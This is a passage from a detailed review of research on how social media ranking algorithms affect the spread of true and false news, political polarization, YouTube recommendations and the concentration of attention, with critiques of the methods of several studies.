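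Lasting dominance can make success depend on luck for people who make a living from posting. In the simulations in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, stronger reliance on popularity left many creators with only about an even chance of a fair outcome. Showing less popular creators slightly more often improved the odds for most of the better creators and slightly hurt the worst.

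### Surprising falsehoods

The claim that falsehoods have an advantage rests largely on Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They studied rumours on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. To find them, they collected replies that linked to a fact-checking site, traced each reply to the original tweet and gathered all of that tweet's retweets. An original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets make up a cascade, so a rumour that ten people tweet independently has ten cascades. The data contained about 126,000 cascades, which some 3 million people had spread more than 4.5 million times.

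False cascades were larger and deeper than true ones, where depth is the number of retweet steps from the original tweet. True cascades rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. After the researchers allowed for differences between the original posters, such as their follower counts, falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted. The users who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and tweeted less than those who spread the truth.

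Vosoughi and colleagues then tested whether false rumours were more novel than true ones, meaning less familiar in topic rather than more recent. They took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and sampled some 25,000 tweets that these users had been exposed to in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumour. Using software trained on 10 million tweets to identify 200 topics, they estimated the mix of topics in each tweet. They counted a rumour as more novel the more its mix differed from that of the earlier tweets. False rumours scored higher on all three measures of this difference, and replies to them contained more words expressing surprise and disgust.

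A rumour can score highly on this measure just because it concerns a subject the user's contacts rarely discuss, even if it is neither surprising nor new. Vosoughi and colleagues said they could not claim that novelty causes retweets, but they did rule out some other explanations. The results held when they removed likely bots, and also in a second sample of 13,240 cascades that three students checked by hand and no fact-checking organisation had examined.

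Comparing cascades also does not fully show how far whole stories travel. A larger fraction of true rumours than false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades, so a true story may reach many people through many small chains. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours in which the true ones got more shares per rumour, though they consider it too small and too early to be conclusive.

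### Comparing cascades of equal size

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the Twitter data. They pointed out that a cascade's size limits its shape. A tweet that only ten people spread can't travel 19 steps, so if false cascades are larger, they will also tend to be deeper and broader, even if people pass on truth and falsehood in the same way. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. The same method left clear differences between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, so it doesn't erase every difference.

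They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are. A small difference in infectiousness can make a large difference in the size of cascades. Suppose each person who shares a true story prompts 0.8 further shares on average, and each person who shares a false one prompts 0.9. The average cascade size is 1/(1 − R), where R is the average number of further shares each person prompts, so the true story's cascades will average 5 sharers and the false story's 10.

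This reply removes the evidence that falsehood spreads in a special, more viral way, but not the finding that false cascades are larger, which matters more for the number of people exposed. Claims about the shape of cascades were already less secure, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to infer who passed a tweet to whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error in such reconstructions grows with the size of the cascade.

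Some difference between true and false rumours remains at the level of single retweets. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) still linked falsehood to more retweets in a regression that held cascade size fixed. The link was stronger further from the original tweet and weaker as a rumour aged. However, people did not respond faster to false rumours, and at the regression's baseline they took about 10% longer.

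None of these studies measured ranking. Most of the rumours spread while Twitter's feed was still newest-first, so falsehoods did not need a ranked feed to spread further than true stories. But ranking could widen the gap without favouring falsehood at all. In the example above, if a ranked feed increased everyone's exposure to both stories by 5% and shares rose in proportion, the 0.8 would become 0.84 and the 0.9 would become 0.945. The average true cascade would grow from 5 sharers to about 6, and the average false one from 10 to about 18. A feed that gave extra exposure to posts with many retweets would widen the gap further. Audits of amplification can measure how much extra exposure real feeds give, but the effect on false stories also depends on how readily the extra viewers share them.

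## The view that ranking moves attention but hardly moves beliefs

Extra exposure to a post matters less if the people who see it rarely change their minds. The main evidence for this limited-effects view comes from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between Meta, which owns both platforms, and 17 outside academics. For three months around the presidential election, the team changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers and compared their survey answers with those of volunteers whose feeds it did not change. The academics took no payment, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block any result. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but also thought that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected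 the overall independence of the researchers" (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

### Three changes to the feed

Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues led two of the experiments. In one, they gave volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed. In the other, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), they removed every reshared post from volunteers' Facebook feeds. The volunteers for this second experiment came from a pool of 193,880 people, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation.

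In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. A source was like-minded if Facebook's software placed that friend, page or group on the same political side as the user. The final sample was 23,377 people.

All three experiments measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The table compares each altered Facebook feed with the ordinary ranked one:

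| | Newest first | No reshares | Less like-minded content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on Facebook | about 21% lower | about 5% lower | no significant change |
| Share of posts from like-minded sources (53.7% in the ordinary feed) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of political posts | 15.2% higher | nearly 20% lower | slightly lower |
| Share of posts from untrustworthy sources | 68.8% higher | 30.6% lower | about 28% lower |
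| Affective polarization | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

Volunteers who kept the ordinary Facebook feed spent 73% more time there than the average US user, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Those on the chronological feed spent only 37% more than the average user, or about a fifth less time than the first group. Iyer reports that people on the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

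The chronological feed also had 43% fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Political posts made up a larger share of the feed, but people spent less time on it. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, they saw about 9% fewer political posts in total and about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout. If the drop in incivility and the rise in posts from untrustworthy sources pushed opinions in opposite directions, their effects could have cancelled out in the surveys.

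The limited-effects view fits opinions better than knowledge. Removing reshares cut the share of political news in the feed by more than half and reduced the volunteers' knowledge of the news. Guess pointed out that reshares include misleading posts but even more material from trustworthy sources. The fall in knowledge was clear among the volunteers, but the researchers were less sure that it would extend to all Facebook users.

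In the like-minded experiment, volunteers with an ordinary feed saw 267 posts on a typical day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Those with the altered feed saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the like-minded posts removed were replaced by posts from sources with no clear leaning. Posts from the other political side rose only from 20.7% of the feed to 27.9%. People were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which offset a little of the change.

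Nyhan and colleagues used eight main measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seeing less like-minded content had an estimated effect of 0.03 SD or smaller on seven of them. The eighth effect, 0.056 SD, was on how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology. The match became slightly closer, if it changed at all, which is the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect.

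Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reading of the results in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). He wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, concluded more narrowly that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes. They didn't know why. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may already have had their effect over many years, or people may get too much of their information elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median US user saw on Facebook, and news 6.7%, which gives some support to the last explanation.

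### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

During the experiments, around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary ranking that were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that these changes made the ranked feed look better than it usually was. Using Facebook data on views of links to more than a thousand news outlets, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

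Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This is the same gap as the 68.8% in the table, which is how much more the chronological feed contained than the ranked one. Bagchi and colleagues thought the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of this gap.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes explain some of the gap between the two feeds, but not most of it. The changes were in effect during 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The changes may have had a larger effect, because a surge in election falsehoods at the same time could have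 hidden part of it. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

In a reply quoted by Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues agreed that their results held only against "the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time of the study". They said their overall conclusions stood and their original paper had already acknowledged the issue. Wagner told the editor of *Science*, which had published the experiment, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the research team had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

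The dispute is mainly about exposure, and it could either support or weaken the view that ranking hardly moves beliefs. If Bagchi and colleagues are right, the emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and opinions still did not diverge. But if Facebook's usual ranking polarizes people and the emergency version did not, a comparison with the emergency version would not show that effect.

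### What a finding of no effect rules out

A change that is not statistically significant can still reflect a real effect, because researchers can rule out only effects outside an estimate's confidence interval. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, in either direction, on all eight of their main measures.

For some measures the limit is much tighter. Nyhan and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. In Stray, Baker and colleagues' *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a browser extension re-ranked people's feeds on three platforms for six months and reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Nyhan and colleagues could probably have detected an effect of that size among their volunteers, so their result is reasonable evidence that cutting like-minded content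 reduces hostility between parties less than those re-rankings did. It is much weaker evidence about effects below 0.02 SD, since halving the smallest detectable effect takes about four times as many people.

A null result also applies only to the change the researchers tested. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical, and they warned that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them. Gauthier and colleagues tested a different change in an experiment on X, and found that switching ranking on shifted some political opinions.

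Three months may also be too short to change a low opinion of the other party that someone formed over ten years of using Facebook. The researchers found no stronger effects among people who had joined more recently, but they still called for experiments on new users and over longer periods.

### Changing one feed or everyone's

Even a very precise experiment of this kind cannot show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed. Nyhan and colleagues altered the feeds of about 14,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users, or about one in 16,000. If those people were evenly spread, a campaigner's page with 160,000 American followers would have had about ten of them, too few to give the campaigner a reason to post anything different.

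If Facebook demoted such posts for all 160,000 followers, the campaigner might soon notice that angry posts no longer reached many people and try another style. Everyone would then see different posts, even people who never think about how their feed works. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* calls these "general equilibrium" effects and notes that the chronological-feed experiment could not capture them.

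The volunteers' friends create a similar problem. A volunteer on the chronological feed saw posts by friends who were still on ranked feeds, and those friends could reshare or argue about only what ranking had shown them. Ranking therefore influenced both groups to some extent, which would make the difference between them smaller than the full effect of ranking.

Stray and colleagues expect that their re-rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because of these network effects and partly because creators would have new incentives. This is plausible, but changing everyone's feed could also weaken an effect or reverse it. For example, a chronological feed rewards accounts for posting often, so a platform-wide switch might lead the most persistent political accounts to post more. Experiments on individuals can't show which of these responses would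 be larger.

### Recommendations and choices on YouTube

Someone who watches one far-right video after another on YouTube may be following the site's recommendations or may simply want to watch them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate these explanations. For their main experiment, they chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of which came from people who watched a lot of far-right content.

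For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar or a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, though a few were still on the homepage after 90. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated the main analysis with a popularity score in place of partisanship,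 they found no consistent effect.

They concluded that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences, but the comparison may overstate the influence of those preferences. Suppose six of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot choosing at random would watch a far-right video 20% of the time, while a viewer who always picked one of the six would watch nothing else. The method attributes the whole difference to the viewer's preferences, even though the viewer might never have found those videos without the sidebar. The real histories probably also include videos that YouTube had recommended at the time.

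The findings don't apply to YouTube's early years either, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in 2023. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, and it said the change cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%.

Bots can't show whether recommendations change opinions, so in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they had built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. The rest got an even split. The average viewing time was 23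 minutes.

The slanted menus changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced menus, and conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than those with balanced menus. Policy opinions mostly did not change. Across the three experiments, only two of the 12 comparisons of opinions between people with slanted and balanced menus showed a significant difference.

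Both exceptions came from the experiment with the largest sample, which was about the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, slanted menus moved conservatives by 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Liu and colleagues consider these effects small, but a shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of the participants moving one step on every five-point question, which is a fair amount for less than half an hour of viewing. Participants were surveyed immediately afterwards, so the shift may not have lasted.

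The fourth experiment tested the idea that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, and for some of them the series became steadily more extreme. The increasingly extreme series changed their opinions no more than a series that stayed at the same level of extremity. Moderates' opinions were affected by whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

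Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out radicalization over months or years, or among a small and susceptible group. Unlike YouTube's recommendations, theirs didn't adapt to each person's viewing history.

### Heavy exposure in a small group

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and argued that harmful content mainly reaches people who look for it, as we would expect if people's own choices drive much of what they see. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking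 videos and end up at Nazi websites.

Budak and colleagues also think that public debate relies too much on large totals. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and the press widely repeated the figure. Far fewer people noticed the estimate that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues infer that the effect on mass opinion was probably small. They want platforms to be held accountable for exposure among the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content, where they see the greatest risk of harm. They also warn that the problem may be worse in countries outside the US and Western Europe, which have been studied little.

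Ranking may still have contributed to the concentration of exposure. Someone who searches for extremist videos today is a motivated viewer, but may have become one after seeing such videos in a feed years earlier. A count of who watches what in a given month can't distinguish that person from someone who already held the same beliefs when they joined the platform.

Concentration also limits what experiments on average opinion can show. Suppose ranking made 1% of users one standard deviation more hostile to the other party and had no effect on anyone else. The average would move by 0.01 SD, about half the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could have detected. They found no significant effects in any of 272 subgroup comparisons, but their sample of 23,377 would include only about 234 of these people. To find an effect on them, the researchers would need to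 know in advance how to identify them. One percent of Facebook's monthly users in the US would be 2.3 million people.

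## What can models fitted to Twitter data show?

Wu and Huberman based their account of attention on votes on Digg, where every visitor saw the same front page. Huberman later helped test whether a tweet's age and current retweet count predict how much attention it will get in the next minute. These predict it fairly well for news accounts. But no user saw a feed in the order the test produced, and other models reproduce Twitter's attention patterns without any ranking algorithm.

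### Ranking as a bandit problem

Huberman and Wu presented their ranking method at a workshop in 2007, a year before they compared page orders for Digg. The method needs only a table of how likely an item is to move from one condition to another, whereas the Digg comparison relied on an equation for how votes grow.

The method treats ranking as a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines and has to decide which to play next. In the classic version, a machine changes only when the gambler plays it. Gittins and Jones proved that the gambler can then give each machine a number, called an index, that depends only on that machine's condition. No strategy does better in the long run than always playing the machine with the highest index.

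A post that a site leaves off its front page keeps changing, because it gets older and some people still find it. In the late 1980s Peter Whittle extended the bandit problem to machines that change while idle, which he called restless bandits, as Niño-Mora recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2023).

In Huberman and Wu's version, a site has many items but room for only a few of them on its "top list". Each round has three steps:

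1. The site looks up each item's state, such as "two minutes old with 20 retweets", and puts the items with the highest index on the top list.
2. Each item on the list earns the reward for its state, which stands for its value to the people who try it.
3. Every item may move to a new state. Items off the list also move, but more slowly, by a factor ε between 0 and 1.

The site's goal is the largest total reward over time, so the index has to take the future into account. Whittle did this by imagining that the site receives a fixed extra reward for each round in which it leaves an item off the list. The item's index is the size of the extra reward at which showing the item and hiding it are equally good. An item that brings little reward now can still have a high index if showing it would soon move it to a valuable state.

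Gittins and Jones's proof doesn't extend to restless bandits. Niño-Mora explains that choosing by index is generally not the best strategy for them, and that finding the best one is impractical when there are many items, even if none of their movements are random. Whittle conjectured that his index would come close to the best strategy when there are many items and many places on the list.

Huberman and Wu also assumed that each item changes state independently of the others. Their method therefore accounts for competition for places on the list, but not for competition among the posts already on it, where a reader who stops to read the first post may never get to the second.

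### The test on five news accounts

Sandra Servia-Rodríguez, Huberman and Sitaram Asur applied the method to Twitter in *Deciding what to display*. For two months they collected tweets from the *New York Times*, BBC Breaking News, CNN Breaking News, the *Huffington Post* and Mashable. The data contained 27,548 tweets and 2,576,853 retweets, or about 94 per tweet. They used the first month to set up the ranking and the second to test it.

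They sorted tweets into ten bands by age and ten by number of retweets so far, which makes 100 states. They added an "unknown" state in which every tweet starts and ends. The reward for a state was a novelty weight multiplied by a popularity weight. Both weights came from average retweet numbers in the first month, scaled so that the largest weight was 1.

The novelty weight was 0.28 for one-minute-old tweets, reached 1 at two minutes and fell to 0.07 for tweets 20 to 59 minutes old. The popularity weight rose from 0.01 for tweets with no retweets to 1 for those with at least 131. Multiplying the two weights gives 1 × 0.11 = 0.11 for a two-minute-old tweet with 20 retweets and 0.07 × 1 = 0.07 for a 30-minute-old tweet with 150 retweets.

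The wide bands create some sudden jumps. At 19 minutes old, a tweet with 150 retweets would have earned 0.21, almost twice as much as the newer tweet. One minute later, it would have earned 0.07.

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues estimated how tweets move between states by counting the moves from one minute to the next in the first month. They treated these as the rates for displayed tweets. They had no data on hidden tweets, so they set ε to 0.1, which makes hidden tweets change state a tenth as fast as displayed ones.

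Because age is part of a tweet's state, this assumption also makes hidden tweets age at a tenth of the normal speed. A two-minute-old tweet that the site left off the list would keep counting as two minutes old for ten minutes on average. The index therefore probably understates how much a news tweet loses by waiting.

The state with the highest index was a two-minute-old tweet with at least 131 retweets. The paper lists the runner-up as (10, 3), which in its notation is a tweet between 20 and 59 minutes old with 19 to 24 retweets and a reward below 0.01. The two numbers are probably reversed, since (3, 10), a three-minute-old tweet with at least 131 retweets, has a reward of 0.92. The unknown state has a reward of zero but ranked 93rd out of 101, above eight states with positive rewards, because a tweet can move from it into a valuable state.

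### How well the ranking scored

For each minute of the second month, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues took the tweets from the past hour and sorted them by index. They then compared this order with the order that would have been best for the following minute. Their measure was normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which starts from this sum over all positions p in the list:

DCG = sum of (2^s(p) − 1) / log(1 + p)

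Here s(p) is the value of the tweet in position p. Dividing by log(1 + p) makes a tweet's value count for less the further down it is. The nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect order scores 1.

A poor ranking can still have an nDCG well above zero. Suppose three tweets have values of 1, 0.44 and 0.07. Swapping the top two gives an nDCG of 0.81, and reversing all three gives 0.62.

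The table shows average scores for the index and two simpler orderings. "Utility" is the reward for a tweet's state one minute later.

| Order | Utility | Retweets in the next minute | Retweets in the next minute, peak hours only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Newest first | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Most popular first | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The index had the highest score in every column. Its settings came from the first month and the scores from the second, so it can't have scored highest because it was fitted to the test tweets. Adding replies to retweets left its score at 0.76, and adding favourites (now called likes) lowered it to 0.69, though Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues considered their data on favourites unreliable.

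They did not report a score for a random order, but a rough one is easy to calculate. The five accounts together posted about 19 tweets an hour. If only one of 19 tweets gets any retweets in the next minute, a random order scores 0.36 on average. Sorting by popularity, which scored 0.46, may therefore have done only a little better than chance, while the index did much better.

A random order would probably get a similar score in busier minutes if the researchers put raw retweet counts into the formula. A tweet with ten new retweets would weigh 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, and a tweet with five would weigh 31, so the score would depend almost entirely on where each order placed the tweet about to get the most retweets.

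The peak hours were midnight to 2 a.m. UTC, which is evening in the United States. Restricting the test to those hours raised the score for sorting by popularity by 0.12, more than the index's lead over newest-first. How much popularity alone can predict therefore depends on the time of day.

### What the scores leave open

The utility score of 0.97 is weak evidence because a tweet's current state almost determines its utility a minute later. For example, a three-minute-old tweet with 85 retweets will be four minutes old by then, and still in the band from 82 to 130 retweets unless it gets at least 46 more. Anyone with the table of weights could predict its next reward as 0.79 × 0.44, or 0.35. The high score confirms that the ranking follows the researchers' definition of value. It doesn't show that readers learned more or found the tweets more useful, although the paper's subtitle refers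 to the "information value" of social media.

The comparison with actual retweets is a fairer test, since the next minute's retweets are not part of a tweet's current state. But it covers only one minute, whereas the bandit method is meant to maximize reward over a longer period. The obvious comparison for a single minute is a greedy rule like the one Wu and Huberman tried on Digg, which multiplies votes by novelty. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues didn't include such a rule, so their results show that age and retweets together predict better than either does alone, but not that the bandit calculation improves on multiplying retweets by novelty.

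Twitter listed tweets newest first at the time, so the steep fall in the novelty weight combines the effects of fading interest and falling visibility, as in the Digg data. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledged that the newest tweets were the most exposed and said this was why newest-first ordering did nearly as well as their index. The index still did better even though users were seeing tweets newest first, which is evidence in its favour.

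If users had been shown the new order, the tweets at the top would have received extra retweets because of their position, so almost any order would score higher once it was displayed. A high nDCG in a live feed would therefore not prove that the top-ranked tweets were the ones readers wanted most.

Retweets had to be used as a measure of attention because Twitter didn't publish view counts for other people's tweets until December 2022. Pfeffer and colleagues used these counts soon afterwards and found that views per second peaked an average of 72 seconds after posting. In the news data, retweets peaked in the second and third minutes, roughly as expected if people retweet soon after seeing a tweet.

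Retweets are a worse guide to how long attention lasts. The median tweet in Pfeffer and colleagues' sample had 3.75 times as many views after a day as after its first 20 minutes. *Whose Advantage?* (2022), which tracked YouTube videos on controversial topics for 120 days, found that people usually stopped tweeting about a video long before others stopped watching it. Retweet data also miss silent readers, as *Interactional and Informational Attention on Twitter* (2019) points out.

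The choice of accounts also limits the result. Most retweets of the news tweets that Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues studied came within an hour, whereas an earlier study they cite found that half of all retweets on Twitter came later than that. The BBC and CNN accounts posted only breaking news and got the most retweets per tweet, while the *Huffington Post* posted the most tweets and got the fewest retweets per tweet. The popularity weight may therefore partly reflect which account a tweet came from.

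Like the Digg equation, the method produced the same order for everyone, and Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues left personalization to future work. They did not measure what anyone believed before or after reading a tweet.

### Competition between equally good memes

Other researchers have explained Twitter's patterns without giving posts any novelty or popularity weights. In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (2012), Weng, Flammini and colleagues used hashtags to identify memes, which are ideas that people copy from each other. According to The Journalist's Resource, their data included about 120 million retweets, 12.5 million users and 1.3 million hashtags, from October 2010 to January 2011.

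Each simulated user had a screen showing the latest posts from followed accounts and a memory of their own posts. Users could introduce new memes or repost old ones, and posts disappeared from both the screen and the memory after a time. Although no meme was better than any other, a few spread widely and lasted while many vanished immediately, much as on Twitter.

*Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), Indiana University's account of the work, reports that the model's results were inconsistent with the data when either the network of followers or the limit on attention was left out. Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, says there that explaining the overall pattern does not require "intrinsic appeal, user influence or external events". Even if the network and limited attention are enough to produce the pattern, the quality of a meme may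 still matter a great deal on the real Twitter.

In *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, Gleeson, Ward and colleagues (2013) simplified the model enough to solve it with equations. Each user's screen holds one meme. At each step, a randomly chosen user either tweets the meme on the screen or, with a small probability μ, introduces a new one. The tweet replaces whatever was on the followers' screens.

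Suppose everyone has ten followers and follows ten accounts, and one tweet in 100 introduces a new meme. A new meme starts on 11 screens, the author's and the ten followers'. On each screen, the meme has a 91% chance of disappearing before the user tweets it, because the ten accounts the user follows are together ten times as likely as the user to tweet next. The chance that it disappears from all 11 screens before anyone tweets it again is about 0.91^11, or 35%.

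In this example, more than a third of memes are tweeted only once, but the average meme gets 100 tweets and the most popular get many thousands. Up to about 18,000 tweets, the distribution follows a power law in which memes with ten times as many tweets are about 32 times as rare. The popular memes are no better than the others, and the model doesn't rank memes by popularity.

Fitting a distribution can at least rule out some models. The power law in this example has an exponent of 1.5, and Gleeson and colleagues cite values close to that for retweeted links, hashtags and YouTube views. Standard models in which people pick items in proportion to their popularity give exponents of 2 or more, so they can't easily explain these data.

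Gleeson and colleagues used a real network of 87,569 Twitter users from a Spanish protest movement to check their model's equations against their own simulation. They did not fit the model to the observed popularity of individual tweets. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* fits a more realistic version to data on how popularity grows over time. The fit required users who remember memes for varying lengths of time, which the simpler model doesn't allow because each user's screen holds only one meme.

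These models produce an extremely unequal distribution of attention from equally good memes without ranking, so such inequality isn't evidence that ranking caused it. Rapid turnover isn't evidence either, because Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reproduced the faster turnover of hashtags without ranking. Ranking could still make either pattern worse, but models that leave it out can't measure by how much.

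A later model from Menczer's group shows how sensitive such conclusions can be to the fit. Qiu and colleagues published it in 2017 in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which later retracted the paper. They gave posts different levels of quality, used real data to set the model's limits on attention, and concluded that low-quality information was as likely to go viral as high-quality information. According to the retraction notice, which Vice quotes, a software bug had produced an incorrect value and the researchers had used erroneous data. The correct data did not support the conclusion. Menczer told Lee, in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*, that limited attention alone did not seem enough to explain the spread of misinformation, at least in this model.

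### Why a few accounts get most of the attention

Memes come and go within days, but some accounts keep large audiences for years. In *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, Zhu and Lerman (2016) followed 5,600 randomly chosen Twitter users from March to October 2014. The top 1% had about half of the retweets and 60% of the followers.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It was 0.94 for followers and 0.90 for retweets. The number of tweets people posted was much more equal, with a coefficient of 0.59, so differences in effort explain only part of the inequality in followers and retweets. That inequality already existed when Twitter's main feed showed the newest tweets first.

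Zhu and Lerman's explanation is that the rich get richer. Retweets and mentions put a user's name in front of new people, some of whom follow the account, and a larger following then brings more retweets. Users with few followers were also more likely to lose the ones they had. In their model, the chance of gaining followers rises with retweets r and mentions m, and the chance of losing them falls with retweets:

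gain = w₁r^α + w₂m^β

loss = w₃r^(−θ)

They divided the three-fifths of users with the most followers into three equal groups and estimated the constants for each group from four months of data. They used each user's follower count on 20 July to predict the count on 14 October. The Gini coefficient of the predicted counts was around 0.94, close to that of the actual counts.

This match is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because the model started from the real follower counts, which were already about as unequal as the ones it had to predict. A forecast of no change would probably have done about as well.

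The equations also have problems. For users outside the top fifth, the fitted value of w₃ is negative, which would mean a negative chance of losing followers. Zhu and Lerman also solved the growth equation incorrectly. The correct solution levels off when everyone on Twitter follows the user, but theirs keeps rising past that point. A model can evidently get the overall inequality right even if its account of individual users makes no sense.

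The model did less well on retweets, which were considerably more unequal in reality than in the model. Zhu and Lerman thought this was because the model tied retweets too closely to how much people post. They also said it was unclear how to extend the model to individual tweets, which are what a feed ranks.

The evidence that retweets attract followers is a correlation. Users who got more retweets also gained more followers, but a comedian who started writing better jokes would get more of both even if nobody ever discovered an account through a retweet.

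### How one person's attention fades

Most of these models describe crowds. Ojer, Radicchi and colleagues (2026) studied individuals instead in *Modeling individual attention dynamics on online social media*, using data from the Reddit community Change My View, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and reward comments that change their minds. They treated these rewards as evidence of the poster's attention in 102,296 discussions with about 6.6 million comments. This measure is strict, because a poster can read a comment carefully without being persuaded.

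In Ojer and colleagues' model, each comment's chance of a reward depends only on how active its author is, and posters do not lose interest as a discussion gets older. Rewards become rarer over time because fewer comments arrive. If 60% of the comments in a discussion come on the first day, the model predicts that 60% of the rewards will too. Ojer and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the timing of rewards depends on how long discussions last and not on how many comments they get.

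The predicted timing closely matched the data. The model predicted the distribution of rewards among commenters less accurately, although Ojer and colleagues described the accuracy as good. The distribution followed a power law with an exponent of 2.19 in the data and 1.86 in the model, a gap several times the stated margins of error. As a result, the ratio of users with 100 rewards to users with ten is about twice as high in the model as in the data.

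A decline in attention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing interest. But the model can't explain why comments stop, because Ojer and colleagues took the daily number of comments from the data. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues note that votes play an important part in ranking on sites such as Reddit. If new comments stop because a discussion falls in rank, then ranking has affected the model's input data, even though the equations don't include it.

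### Why a good fit doesn't identify a cause

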